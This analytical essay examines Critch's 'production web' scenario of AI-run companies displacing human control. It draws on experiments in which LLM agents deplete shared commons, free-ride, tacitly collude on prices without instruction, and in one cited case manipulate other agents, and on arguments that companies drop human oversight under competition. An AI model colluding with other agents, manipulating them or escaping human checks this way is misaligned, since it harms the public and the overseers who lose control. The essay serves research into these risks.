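Christiano thought Critch had skipped the most important step, which was explaining how software that served the companies' owners could produce an economy that ruined them. In his view, that outcome would be a serious bargaining failure among the software systems.

Critch accepted the term "bargaining failure", replying that it applies "if everyone ends up participating in a system that everyone thinks is bad", and that the essay would have been clearer if it had said so more often. The quoted condition roughly describes an outcome off the Pareto frontier, so it also supports the label of conflict. Critch also pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle to a deal among the boards, presumably because an agreement among rivals to work more slowly can look like a cartel.

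The failure needs more explanation than that, because rivals who meet repeatedly can often keep a deal without any contract. Suppose that the two boards play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and that each will keep its checks until the other drops them and then never again. A board that cheats gains 1 this month and loses 2 in every later month. If $\delta$ is the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now, cheating doesn't pay when

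$$1 \leq \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Even very impatient boards would meet that condition, but it gets much harder to meet if cheating stays hidden. If a rival needs $L$ months to discover that the checks have gone, the requirement becomes $\delta^L \geq 1/3$, so with a twelve-month delay $\delta$ must be at least about 0.91. In version 1a, audits of the companies reveal very little and deals happen too fast for banks to follow, so a board might well take a long time to find out what its competitors had done. Having thousands of companies, with new ones steadily arriving, would make the agreement harder still.

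Hammond and colleagues name two widely recognised causes of costly conflict: uncertainty about what the other side will do, and the inability to make credible promises. Both apply to the boards. A board's promise to keep human checks is hard to believe if nobody outside the company can see whether people are really checking.

Critch also has to explain why the companies are so good at other deals, since in the story they negotiate faster and more inventively than any human firm. Critch argues that they bargain well over simple objectives, such as production, but fail over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values, and over anything that would reduce production. This is plausible for values that are hard to put into words. It is less convincing for oxygen, because a treaty could set a minimum level in one line, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted particular chemicals.

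Kosoy found it plausible that aligning individual AI systems would be enough to solve the bargaining problem, but thought the question needed more research. People with aligned but uncooperative systems could ask them to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

Another commenter objected with a story about war in which military AI systems mostly share their leaders' aims but are bad at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats and sincerely persuade their leaders that the threats are safe, until something sets them off. Shulman agreed that bargaining can fail, but found it hard to believe that leaders would give irreversible control to systems too incompetent to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders may assume that a system that beats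 them at many tasks is also better at this one.

Christiano didn't think that reducing competition was the obvious remedy. He thought a company could keep competing and deliver the proceeds to its shareholders, and that this would slow growth very little. Critch thought it would slow growth more, a disagreement that belongs with the question of selection pressures.

### What AI agents do with a shared lake

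The comment thread contains almost no evidence about how AI agents behave when they share a resource they can destroy. Researchers have since run many experiments on this question, and the results are more relevant to the story's depleted resources than to the boards' decision to stop checking.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The catches then become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

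With these numbers, the agents' interests conflict. Once they are taking the full 50 tons, an agent that catches an extra ton gains one ton but leaves two fewer in the lake next month. If the five agents share that loss equally, each bears only 0.4 tons of it, while a sole owner of the lake would bear all of it.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in GovSim, with five runs in each scenario. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3 per cent). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six, while most of the models never succeeded. Hammond and colleagues use GovSim as a case study of conflict and report that agents destroyed the resource in nearly half of all cases, but that is the failure rate of GPT-4o alone, and the other models did worse.

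Some of these failures are not good evidence of conflict. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Groups lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence explaining that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Many of the models evidently didn't understand what overfishing would do, and a sole owner with the same misunderstanding would have emptied the lake too. Other results concern how the agents dealt with each other. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more, and a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

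*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, cites GovSim as a demonstration of "shared resource management failure", in which agents rationally pursue their principals' objectives and together degrade a common resource. This definition closely resembles Critch's view of the production web. But the agents in GovSim have no principals. They fish for themselves, and they lose their livelihood when the resource is gone, unlike the machines in Critch's ending.

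### Do more capable models do better?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI improves but think conflict may get worse, so the label affects how worried we should be about a future production web. In GovSim, the strongest models of 2024 preserved the resource most often. That may not mean conflict will ease as AI improves, because those models were partly correcting a misunderstanding. Once every agent understands the lake, a cleverer agent may also see more clearly what it could gain by cheating.

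Some later results fit that suspicion. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing. When GPT-4o worked through five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its rate of cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps it cooperated in only a third of trials. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in such games. The agents in the GPT-4o experiment played only once, so each did best for itself by paying nothing. Companies that expect to trade for years have more reason to cooperate.

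Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, varied the agents' power. Four copies of a model shared a pool of 120 dollars. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to a limit of 120 dollars. GPT-5 preserved the pool for twelve rounds in every run when all four agents were equal, and also when one agent, the "boss", chose last but could take no more than the others. When the last agent was a "king" that could take everything left, the pool never lasted twelve rounds, and it lasted 3.8 on average.

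The king's greed left it worse off than a member of a group of equals. With equal agents, the GPT-5 group earned 925 in total, or about 231 each. With a king, the group's total averaged 185, so the king would have earned less than 231 even if it had kept everything. This is conflict in the report's sense, because every agent would have preferred another outcome that was available to them.

GPT-4o matched GPT-5's 100 per cent score with equal agents in Borah's game. That game is also easier than GovSim, because each agent earns a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool, so the higher score than GovSim's 53 per cent isn't good evidence that newer models have learned to share. In the runs with a king, GPT-4o always preserved the pool and GPT-5 always failed. The much weaker GPT-4o mini lost the pool in the first round, so the results don't show a steady trend in either direction. There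 were only five runs per condition, but they show that a model's good behaviour among equals doesn't reliably predict its behaviour when it has more power than the rest.

The leader's character also matters. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), which used a similar commons, every group with a permanently prosocial leader survived, while groups with a permanently competitive leader collapsed after one cycle.

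### Where the labels come apart in experiments

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve. They instructed each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and didn't let the agents communicate. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could renew itself at that rate or faster. When the maximum renewal was 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours, all three ran it down, damaging their own later supply.

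Scarcity didn't force the language models to deplete the reserve. The researchers calculated that purely selfish agents would preserve it in every condition if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. At 90 per cent, they would deplete it under scarcity, which is roughly what the language models did. Selfishness therefore ruined this commons only when combined with impatience. Critch similarly described profit maximisation in the production web as a goal that companies pursue short-sightedly because they fail to agree on something better.

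Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a "coordination failure" and cite another classification that treats this pattern as miscoordination. By Hammond and colleagues' definition it is conflict, because each of the four agents wanted electricity for itself. That definition applies regardless of why the agents missed the better outcome, whether through greed, impatience or bad arithmetic.

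Hammond and colleagues mention that agents built from the same model might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. The companies in the production web use variants of one algorithm, so this could in principle help them cooperate. In the experiment, the four agents sharing the energy reserve were identical and depleted it anyway. However, they saw only the state of the reserve and their own situation, so they had little reason to think about who the others were.

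Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of failure with the same set-up in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked models to write strategies for several games, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. In the commons game, groups of 64 strategies by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got only halfway from the worst possible result to the best, even when every strategy was meant to serve the group. This is miscoordination, because the agents had roughly the same goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well in the same test.

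Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied whichever assistants earned more. In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish assistants, and the commons game finished only 15 per cent of the way from the worst result to the best. In groups of four, the figure was 91 per cent. This second failure is conflict, and selection among users contributed to it. The effect of group size is worrying for an economy of thousands of companies.

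None of these agents could make binding rules, as Critch wanted the boards to do. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added that power to a version of GovSim. Five agents could propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent across eight models, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could sustainably supply only 28 units per round and the five agents needed 35, only 2.5 per cent of runs succeeded with laws and none succeeded without them.

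Twenty-eight units are enough for four agents, so removing one agent would have been better for the other four than a collapse, and no worse in the end for the one that was going to starve anyway. The agents often drafted laws to do this and then voted them down. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal came later and the preview named nobody. The agents could identify a solution, but they usually rejected it when they knew who would lose.

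A shared treasury helped. When groups under the same scarcity started with 100 units in reserve, they succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five agents stayed. Deals are easier when the losers can be compensated. The companies in Critch's story are rich enough to give their former workers very generous retirement packages, so they could presumably afford to compensate a rival for slowing down, which makes the boards' failure to agree harder to explain.

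## Does trade among automated companies count as collusion?

If only the companies' output counts, the production web isn't a case of conflict, and collusion is the only failure mode that could still apply. The companies cooperate by trading, and the story ends badly for everyone else. But they sell to people at very low prices, whereas colluding firms normally keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues define collusion broadly enough to include such trade, although most of the evidence on AI collusion concerns high prices.

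### A definition wider than price fixing

In economics and law, collusion generally means that two or more parties secretly cooperate at someone else's expense, usually breaking a law, rule or ethical standard. It is explicit if the parties communicate, as when two bakers meet to set the price of bread. It is tacit if they don't, as when each baker keeps prices high for fear that the other would answer a cut with a deeper one.

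Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which departs from ordinary usage in three ways. First, the systems may not intend to collude, since it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything. Second, explicit and tacit collusion may be hard to tell apart, because AI systems can communicate in ways very unlike human speech, or act in coordinated ways because of a common cause such as similar training. Third, AI systems may collude even when they have no reason to compete, if their interests are complementary and they do something together that people don't want. Hammond and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned".

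Joint misalignment fits the production web best. A mine needs electricity and a power station needs metal, so each gains when the other grows. Unlike companies that fix prices, they have no incentive to undercut each other.

The report's scope excludes systems that fail their own principals, so several misaligned companies side by side wouldn't be enough. The group has to do something harmful that its members couldn't do separately. In the story, this is running without outside suppliers: no mine could cut its ties to the human economy alone, but a mine, a power station, a builder and a robot factory could do it together. (Whether the group also has goals of its own is a separate question.)

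### Rivals and trading partners

People want firms in a market to compete with some firms and cooperate with others. Hammond and colleagues use markets as their main example of where cooperation is unwanted, because competition makes markets efficient. Cooperation is unwanted between two mines that sell the same ore, but not between a mine and a power station, because markets exist so that firms like these can trade.

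In the story, Critch's companies seem to compete normally with their rivals. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and goods become cheap. These low prices make it unlikely that rivals have divided the customers among themselves, because firms usually do that to charge more. Such a division is possible in principle, though. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern firms run by language models, describes a 2024 experiment in which such firms divided a simulated market for several goods without communicating directly.

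Trading partners can collude too. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and their sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Shoppers lose even though nobody has agreed to anything. "Vertical" means that the parties occupy different positions in a supply chain, as the mine and the power station do. This kind of collusion resembles the production web more than a cartel does, but Affonso's shoppers get a bad deal on the purchase itself, while the web's customers get a bargain and suffer later for other reasons.

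The delay makes it hard to say when the trade becomes unwanted. Nearly everyone wants it in the early years. Later, the same kind of trade lets the companies operate without people, but no particular contract marks the change. A regulator using the report's definition would have to declare the trade unwanted while customers were still enjoying it, and the definition sets no threshold for this.

### An economy nobody can audit

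A cartel hides its dealings because discovery would end it, but in version 1a the companies' dealings become unreadable only as a side effect of the switch to faster digital currencies. Hammond and colleagues also warn of this kind of opacity, writing that AI systems may operate "inscrutably due to the speed, scale, complexity, or subtlety of their actions".

Secrecy can't be essential to the bad ending, because humanity also dies out in version 1c despite the reporting rules. The report's definition doesn't require secrecy either, only that the cooperation be unwanted.

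The companies might be colluding in the ordinary sense in one case: if they are merely appeasing humanity, as the boards fear, and providing cheap goods costs them money. Every company benefits while the public stays calm, but each could save money by leaving the others to keep it calm. If they all keep providing cheap goods anyway, they are cooperating covertly and at the public's expense.

But a company might also sell cheaply just because its rivals do, which requires no cooperation. Critch doesn't specify which is happening, and the prices would look the same either way. An investigator might learn more from a company that tried to sell less to people. If its rivals took its customers, that would suggest competition. If its suppliers cut it off until it resumed normal sales, that would be good evidence of collusion.

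### Why low prices would satisfy the law

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies' opponents lose under the consumer welfare standard. The standard covers the quantity and quality of goods as well as their price, but an opponent still has to show that buyers are worse off or will be.

An invented example shows what such a test can miss. At a price of $P$, people buy $100-P$ units of a good. Making each unit costs 20 and also does $h$ worth of damage to water or air, which nobody pays for. Competing firms would push the price down to 20, while a cartel would earn the most by charging 60.

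| | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Buyers' gain | 3,200 | 800 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Unpaid damage | $80h$ | $40h$ |

The buyers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. By that measure, competition is better by 2,400, whatever $h$ is. Adding the profit and subtracting the damage gives $3{,}200-80h$ for competition and $2{,}400-40h$ for the cartel, so the cartel is better once $h$ exceeds 20. When each unit does enough damage, competing firms can do more harm than firms that fix prices, because they produce more.

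The production web's ending is closer to this than to price fixing. Breaking up the companies to increase competition might even speed up the loss of water and farmland.

Antitrust law does recognise one way that low prices can hurt buyers. A firm may sell below cost until its rivals go bankrupt, then raise its prices. But the web's goods are cheap because they cost little to make, and its companies have no plan to recover early losses from customers. Harm to buyers should become visible when the companies start to produce less for people, but by then their facilities are too well defended for a court order to have any effect.

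Cheap goods might defeat an antitrust case, but Critch's legal argument overlooks laws about water, air and land. A farmer suing over a dried-up river wouldn't need to prove that prices rose. Version 1c suggests a better explanation for the law's failure, since governments that loosen their rules to attract the companies could loosen environmental rules too.

Even ordinary price collusion by software can escape the law. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between firms rather than on high prices. A firm that adopts pricing software without talking to its rivals therefore breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise. The production web would be even harder to prosecute because its prices fall.

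### Pricing programs and petrol stations

Economists had studied price collusion by software before language models could set prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated competition between programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to the higher price.

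Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, review doubts that this would happen in practice, because such programs need long and costly training and rivals can easily exploit them.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Hammond and colleagues use it as a case study of collusion, reporting that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets. These figures match those in a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues, but the case study leaves out that the 28 per cent rise occurred only where both stations had adopted the software, and that margins didn't change where only one had.

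The numbers later changed too. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published the final version under the same title and found the same pattern. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, reported estimates from the accepted version that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent overall, and by almost 40 per cent in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, compared with similar markets where none did. The case study's figures are therefore out of date and understate the effect.

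A large rise in margins can raise the price only slightly. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40 per cent higher margin adds 3.2 cents, or about 2.3 per cent, to the price.

The researchers also had to infer which stations used the software. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Because stations with unusual prospects might be more likely to adopt, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to estimate the software's effect.

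The results fit collusion better than most other explanations. Software that only predicted demand well should have helped stations without competitors too. Where all the stations in a market adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Clark and Ershov are more cautious, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

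The researchers also could not observe which software each station used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations bought theirs from the same company, a2i Systems. If rivals use the same program, its supplier can end up coordinating their prices even if the rivals never contact each other. The production web's companies also run variants of one algorithm, so they might act in coordination for the same reason.

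### What language models do with prices

Language models avoid much of the practical difficulty with Q-learning, because they don't need separate training for each market. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. In every period, each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its future self and set a price. Leaving out a scaling for currency, the number of units that seller $i$ sold was

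$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

and each unit cost 1 to make. The agents didn't know this formula.

If each seller considers only the current period, both end up charging about 1.47 and earning about 22. If a single owner set both prices, it would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 from each product. But a seller that cut its price to 1.60 while the other stayed at 1.93 would earn about 41, and the other about 17. High prices therefore last only if the sellers expect to lose more later from a price cut than they gain now.

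The researchers never told the agents to collude, punish price cuts or avoid price wars, and didn't reveal that the competitor was also a computer. Both prompts still led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to profits close to a monopolist's, while the one that mentioned the extra sales from lower prices had a weaker effect. When the researchers restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. They found high prices again with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

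The agents in this experiment colluded without being told to, which supports Hammond and colleagues' decision not to require intent. The result is less relevant to the production web story, because high prices also reduce output. At the monopoly price, the two sellers together sell about 73 units per period, compared with 94 at the competitive price.

The effect also varies with the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-focused prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, average prices were below the competitive level. Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not eliminate it, simulated damages for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive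 level, and adding a seller lowered them most. The two more effective remedies would not help against the production web, where there is no overcharge to penalise and another low-cost producer would only add to output.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed which AI sellers were competing. Most of the sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and the researchers made some of them "patient" by telling them to value future profits.

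| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

With five sellers, the agents never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 periods. Tacit price fixing should therefore be difficult in an economy with many competing companies in each sector, which is consistent with the low prices in Critch's story. But companies may still tacitly fix prices when one has a stronger model than another. In the mixed pair, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

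How a company sets up its AI can matter even more. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one set-up, each agent saw the full record of its rival's prices and chose a new price every period. When two such agents competed, consumers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. In another, each agent saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. Consumers then kept 95 per cent. These results show that an auditor can't predict prices from the model and its instructions alone. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

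Another of their experiments resembles the production web more closely. They put an agent with the second set-up against older, slow-learning pricing programs, including relatives of Q-learning. The agent usually won by undercutting them, and earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods. Consumers kept 72 to 84 per cent of the gains from trade. The agent's advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned, so it depends on slow competitors. Where competitors are slow, a company would have good reason to adopt such an agent, its rivals would lose business, and customers would have little reason to object. This is roughly how Critch's story begins, but nothing in the experiment resembles the later loss of human control.

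### Why companies might agree on prices but not on safety

If Critch is right that the machines would bargain well over production but badly over human values and anything that reduced output, the same companies could be in collusion and conflict at once. Trading partners would cooperate in ways that harm the public, while rival boards would fail to reach a deal they all wanted.

The pricing experiments partly support this. A price is a single number, and agents can often settle on a high one without discussing it. But high prices usually mean lower output, so these agents are holding back production for a shared benefit, which Critch expected to be difficult.

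Rivals' knowledge of each other's actions may explain the difference better than the simplicity of their objective. In a market with differentiated products, Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving only one agent access to its rival's past prices reduced the excess from 22 to 7 per cent. A seller can punish a rival for cutting prices only if it finds out, and the same is true of a board whose rival drops its human checks.

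Prices can stay well above the competitive level even when only one of two agents sees its rival's prices, as happened in a single run by Bichler and colleagues. The agent with less information learned from its own sales that it could charge more, and it earned 71 per cent of the profit late in the run.

If visibility is the main obstacle, the boards could make a safety agreement easier to keep by publishing reliable records of their human checks. Germany similarly requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, but Clark and Ershov point out that this also lets pricing software monitor competitors perfectly. A disclosure rule for the production web would therefore need to show whether people were still in control without helping rivals fix prices.

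## Do selection pressures explain why companies drop human control?

Even if every board could see its rivals' human checks, a company that kept its own checks might still lose business to companies that didn't. This is the competitive pressure to produce that drives Critch's story. Most of it falls outside the 2025 report's third risk factor, selection pressures, because Hammond and colleagues use that heading for forces that shape the traits of individual AI agents. In Critch's story, the people who run companies give up control because they expect to fall behind if they don't. Companies that refuse could then lose out through selection among companies, but how quickly depends on how much the human checks cost.

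### Competition without selection

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing which characteristics and behaviours thrive or disappear. They add in a footnote that these are "not the same as competitive pressures", which can exist even where nothing can adapt.

Competitive pressure and selection pressure can each occur without the other. A ferry company with one old ship is under competitive pressure from the day a bridge opens nearby, even though it can't change anything about the ship. A developer with no rivals puts selection pressure on a spam filter by rewarding accuracy during training.

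The boards in Critch's story can adapt by thinking ahead. A board that expects to lose customers can abolish human approval immediately and keep running the same software. In the prisoner's dilemma between boards, each does better by dropping its checks whatever the other does. That incentive exists even in a single round, and it doesn't require generations of AI agents or any change in their traits.

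Critch doesn't separate competition from selection. Critch's discussion of the fast version of the story describes competitive pressures "selecting for agents (companies, DAOs, etc.)" that produce things more quickly. So the story does involve selection, but the selection is among companies.

### Three levels of selection

Selection could act at three levels in an economy like this one.

| Level | What changes or spreads | Does the report's section on selection cover it? | What it does in the story |
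|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The parameters of one AI system | Yes, as its main example | Gives the companies their opaque objectives |
| Adoption | Software that developers and companies keep, copy or replace | Yes, more briefly | Spreads the management assistants |
| Survival of companies | Companies that grow, shrink or close | No | Makes it costly to keep human control |

Hammond and colleagues consider gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters to improve its score on a training objective, the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. They compare it to the development of a single organism. They see decisions by developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban as more like the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. They think the replacement of agents after deployment could become more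 relevant.

They fear that both could give agents bad dispositions or dangerous capabilities. Competition may have made humans vengeful, deceptive and spiteful towards outsiders, and it could do the same to AI agents if developers select them for outperforming other agents. Agents that keep exploiting each other's weaknesses may also acquire skills nobody planned. In one experiment they cite, an agent learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel.

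Critch's story assumes much less about training, only that it leaves the companies with objectives nobody can interpret. Humans lose control at the other two levels, when companies adopt the software and when those that hold back fall behind.

Adoption alone can't explain why companies drop human control either. Two companies could run identical copies of the same management assistant and differ only in whether a person has to approve its decisions. Selection among AI agents can't explain that difference, because the agents are the same. It is a difference between companies, which the report's section doesn't track.

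### Hendrycks starts from firms and armies

In their review of earlier work, Hammond and colleagues say that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), like Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), looks at multi-agent risks mostly in evolutionary terms, but that this is mainly restricted to competition among "non-AI actors (such as firms or states)". The competition that drives Critch's story is also among companies and governments, so by the report's own account it is closer to this earlier work than to what the report adds.

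In the first half of Hendrycks's argument, companies drop human control because of selection pressures. In a fictional scenario that closely resembles Critch's, people at first check the AI systems' output carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the oversight to save time. An AI that has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions gets a vaguer instruction to run the next campaign. Later it may get access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist handing over control lose out to those that don't.

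The second half is about the AI agents themselves. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Over many generations this favours "selfish" agents, by which Hendrycks means agents that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Hammond and colleagues also cite Hendrycks for this point in their section on selection pressures, so their description of the work as mostly about firms and states is incomplete.

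Companies can drop human oversight without selecting for selfish software, and the reverse is also possible. They might remove oversight from software that has no selfish traits, simply because approval takes time. They might also keep every human check and still select for selfish software, if the checks are bad at detecting it. Critch's story requires the loss of oversight and is compatible with selfish software.

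In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs docile by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, and they have reasons to weed out those that seem deceitful or power-hungry. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal AI.

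In the production web, the breeders are companies that want productivity. They don't want to create software that endangers people, but they don't select against it either if the danger doesn't affect their accounts. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes that none of the companies intended. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision. In version 1a, the systems may reach that point when one company's engineer assistant begins to write upgrades for the management assistant, but this depends on whether a person still decides which upgrades to install, which Critch doesn't specify.

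Their framework also makes companies a poor match for natural selection in its full sense. They class growth without clear reproduction, as in empires and human societies, as a marginal case. A company that doubles its sales has grown without reproducing. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes their lines of descent. This is a good reason to be careful with biological analogies, but a slow company can still lose its customers.

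### How long would it take?

The speed of selection among companies is easy to calculate in a simplified case. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Critch or from Hammond and colleagues. Suppose that companies without human checks grow faster than the others by $s$ a year, and that no company changes its policy. If $x$ is the market share of the companies that keep their checks, the odds $x/(1-x)$ fall by a factor of $e^{-s}$ each year:

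$$\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)} = \frac{x(0)}{1-x(0)}\,e^{-st}.$$

A share of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and a share of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, the odds must fall by a factor of 81, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 81}{s} \approx \frac{4.39}{s} \text{ years}.$$

This takes about 220 years with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year ($s = 0.02$) and 22 years with an advantage of 20 points ($s = 0.2$).

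Companies can be outcompeted, in the sense of losing market share, and still grow. Suppose that the companies with checks start at a total size of 90 and grow at 3 per cent a year, while the others start at 10. If $s$ is 0.2, then after 22 years the companies with checks have nearly doubled in size to 174, but they have only a tenth of the market because the others have reached about 1,570. In the slow case, with $s = 0.02$, the companies with checks would be more than 700 times their original size by the time their share fell to 10 per cent.

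Market share matters more for things in fixed supply. If both groups spent the same fraction of their wealth on farmland, the careful companies and the people they serve would go from owning 90 per cent of it to 10 per cent, even though they could afford nearly twice as many manufactured goods. This is quite close to how the production web story ends. The careful companies would do worse in a market that didn't grow, where they would shrink to a ninth of their original size.

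Given the preference for automated partners in the 2023 version, the advantage probably grows as more companies drop human approval, rather than staying constant. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Hammond and colleagues recommend studying it in AI agents. Suppose the advantage is 0.2 multiplied by the market share of the companies without human approval. It is then only 0.02 when they have 10 per cent of the market. From there, they need about 51 years to reach half the market, but only 15 more to reach 90 per cent. A regulator who judged the danger by the first few decades would badly underestimate it.

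The assumption that nobody changes policy matters even more. A board that sees a rival growing faster can copy it, and the change takes only as long as the board's decision. The calculation gives the speed of selection among companies acting alone. Competitive pressure can work much faster, because boards respond to losses they expect. An advantage of 2 points a year would not eliminate careful companies within anyone's career, but it might persuade their boards to change policy.

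### Is it expensive to keep human values?

Christiano and Critch's main disagreements included the size of $s$. Christiano thought that preserving human values reduces a company's efficiency very little, so companies that ignore them would win extremely slowly. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but thought that the early advantage of ignoring human values was not tiny.

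Christiano gave an example. If everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of their income and you reinvest 95 per cent, your share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. The arithmetic is roughly right if the economy doubles each time people reinvest. Growth by a factor of 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings, and at each one your share is multiplied by $95/99$:

$$\left(\frac{95}{99}\right)^{13.3} \approx 0.58.$$

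If you spent five times as much of your income on human purposes as the others do, you would lose about two fifths of your market share after enormous growth. Falling from 90 to 10 per cent of the market at this rate would take about 107 doublings, or growth by a factor of about $10^{32}$, which is impossible for any economy on Earth.

The timescale in this example depends on how fast the economy grows. If AI made the whole economy grow ten times as fast, an advantage of 0.02 a year could become 0.2, and two centuries would shrink to two decades. But people would also be far richer by the end of those two decades, so the shorter timescale doesn't weaken Christiano's claim that they could afford what they value.

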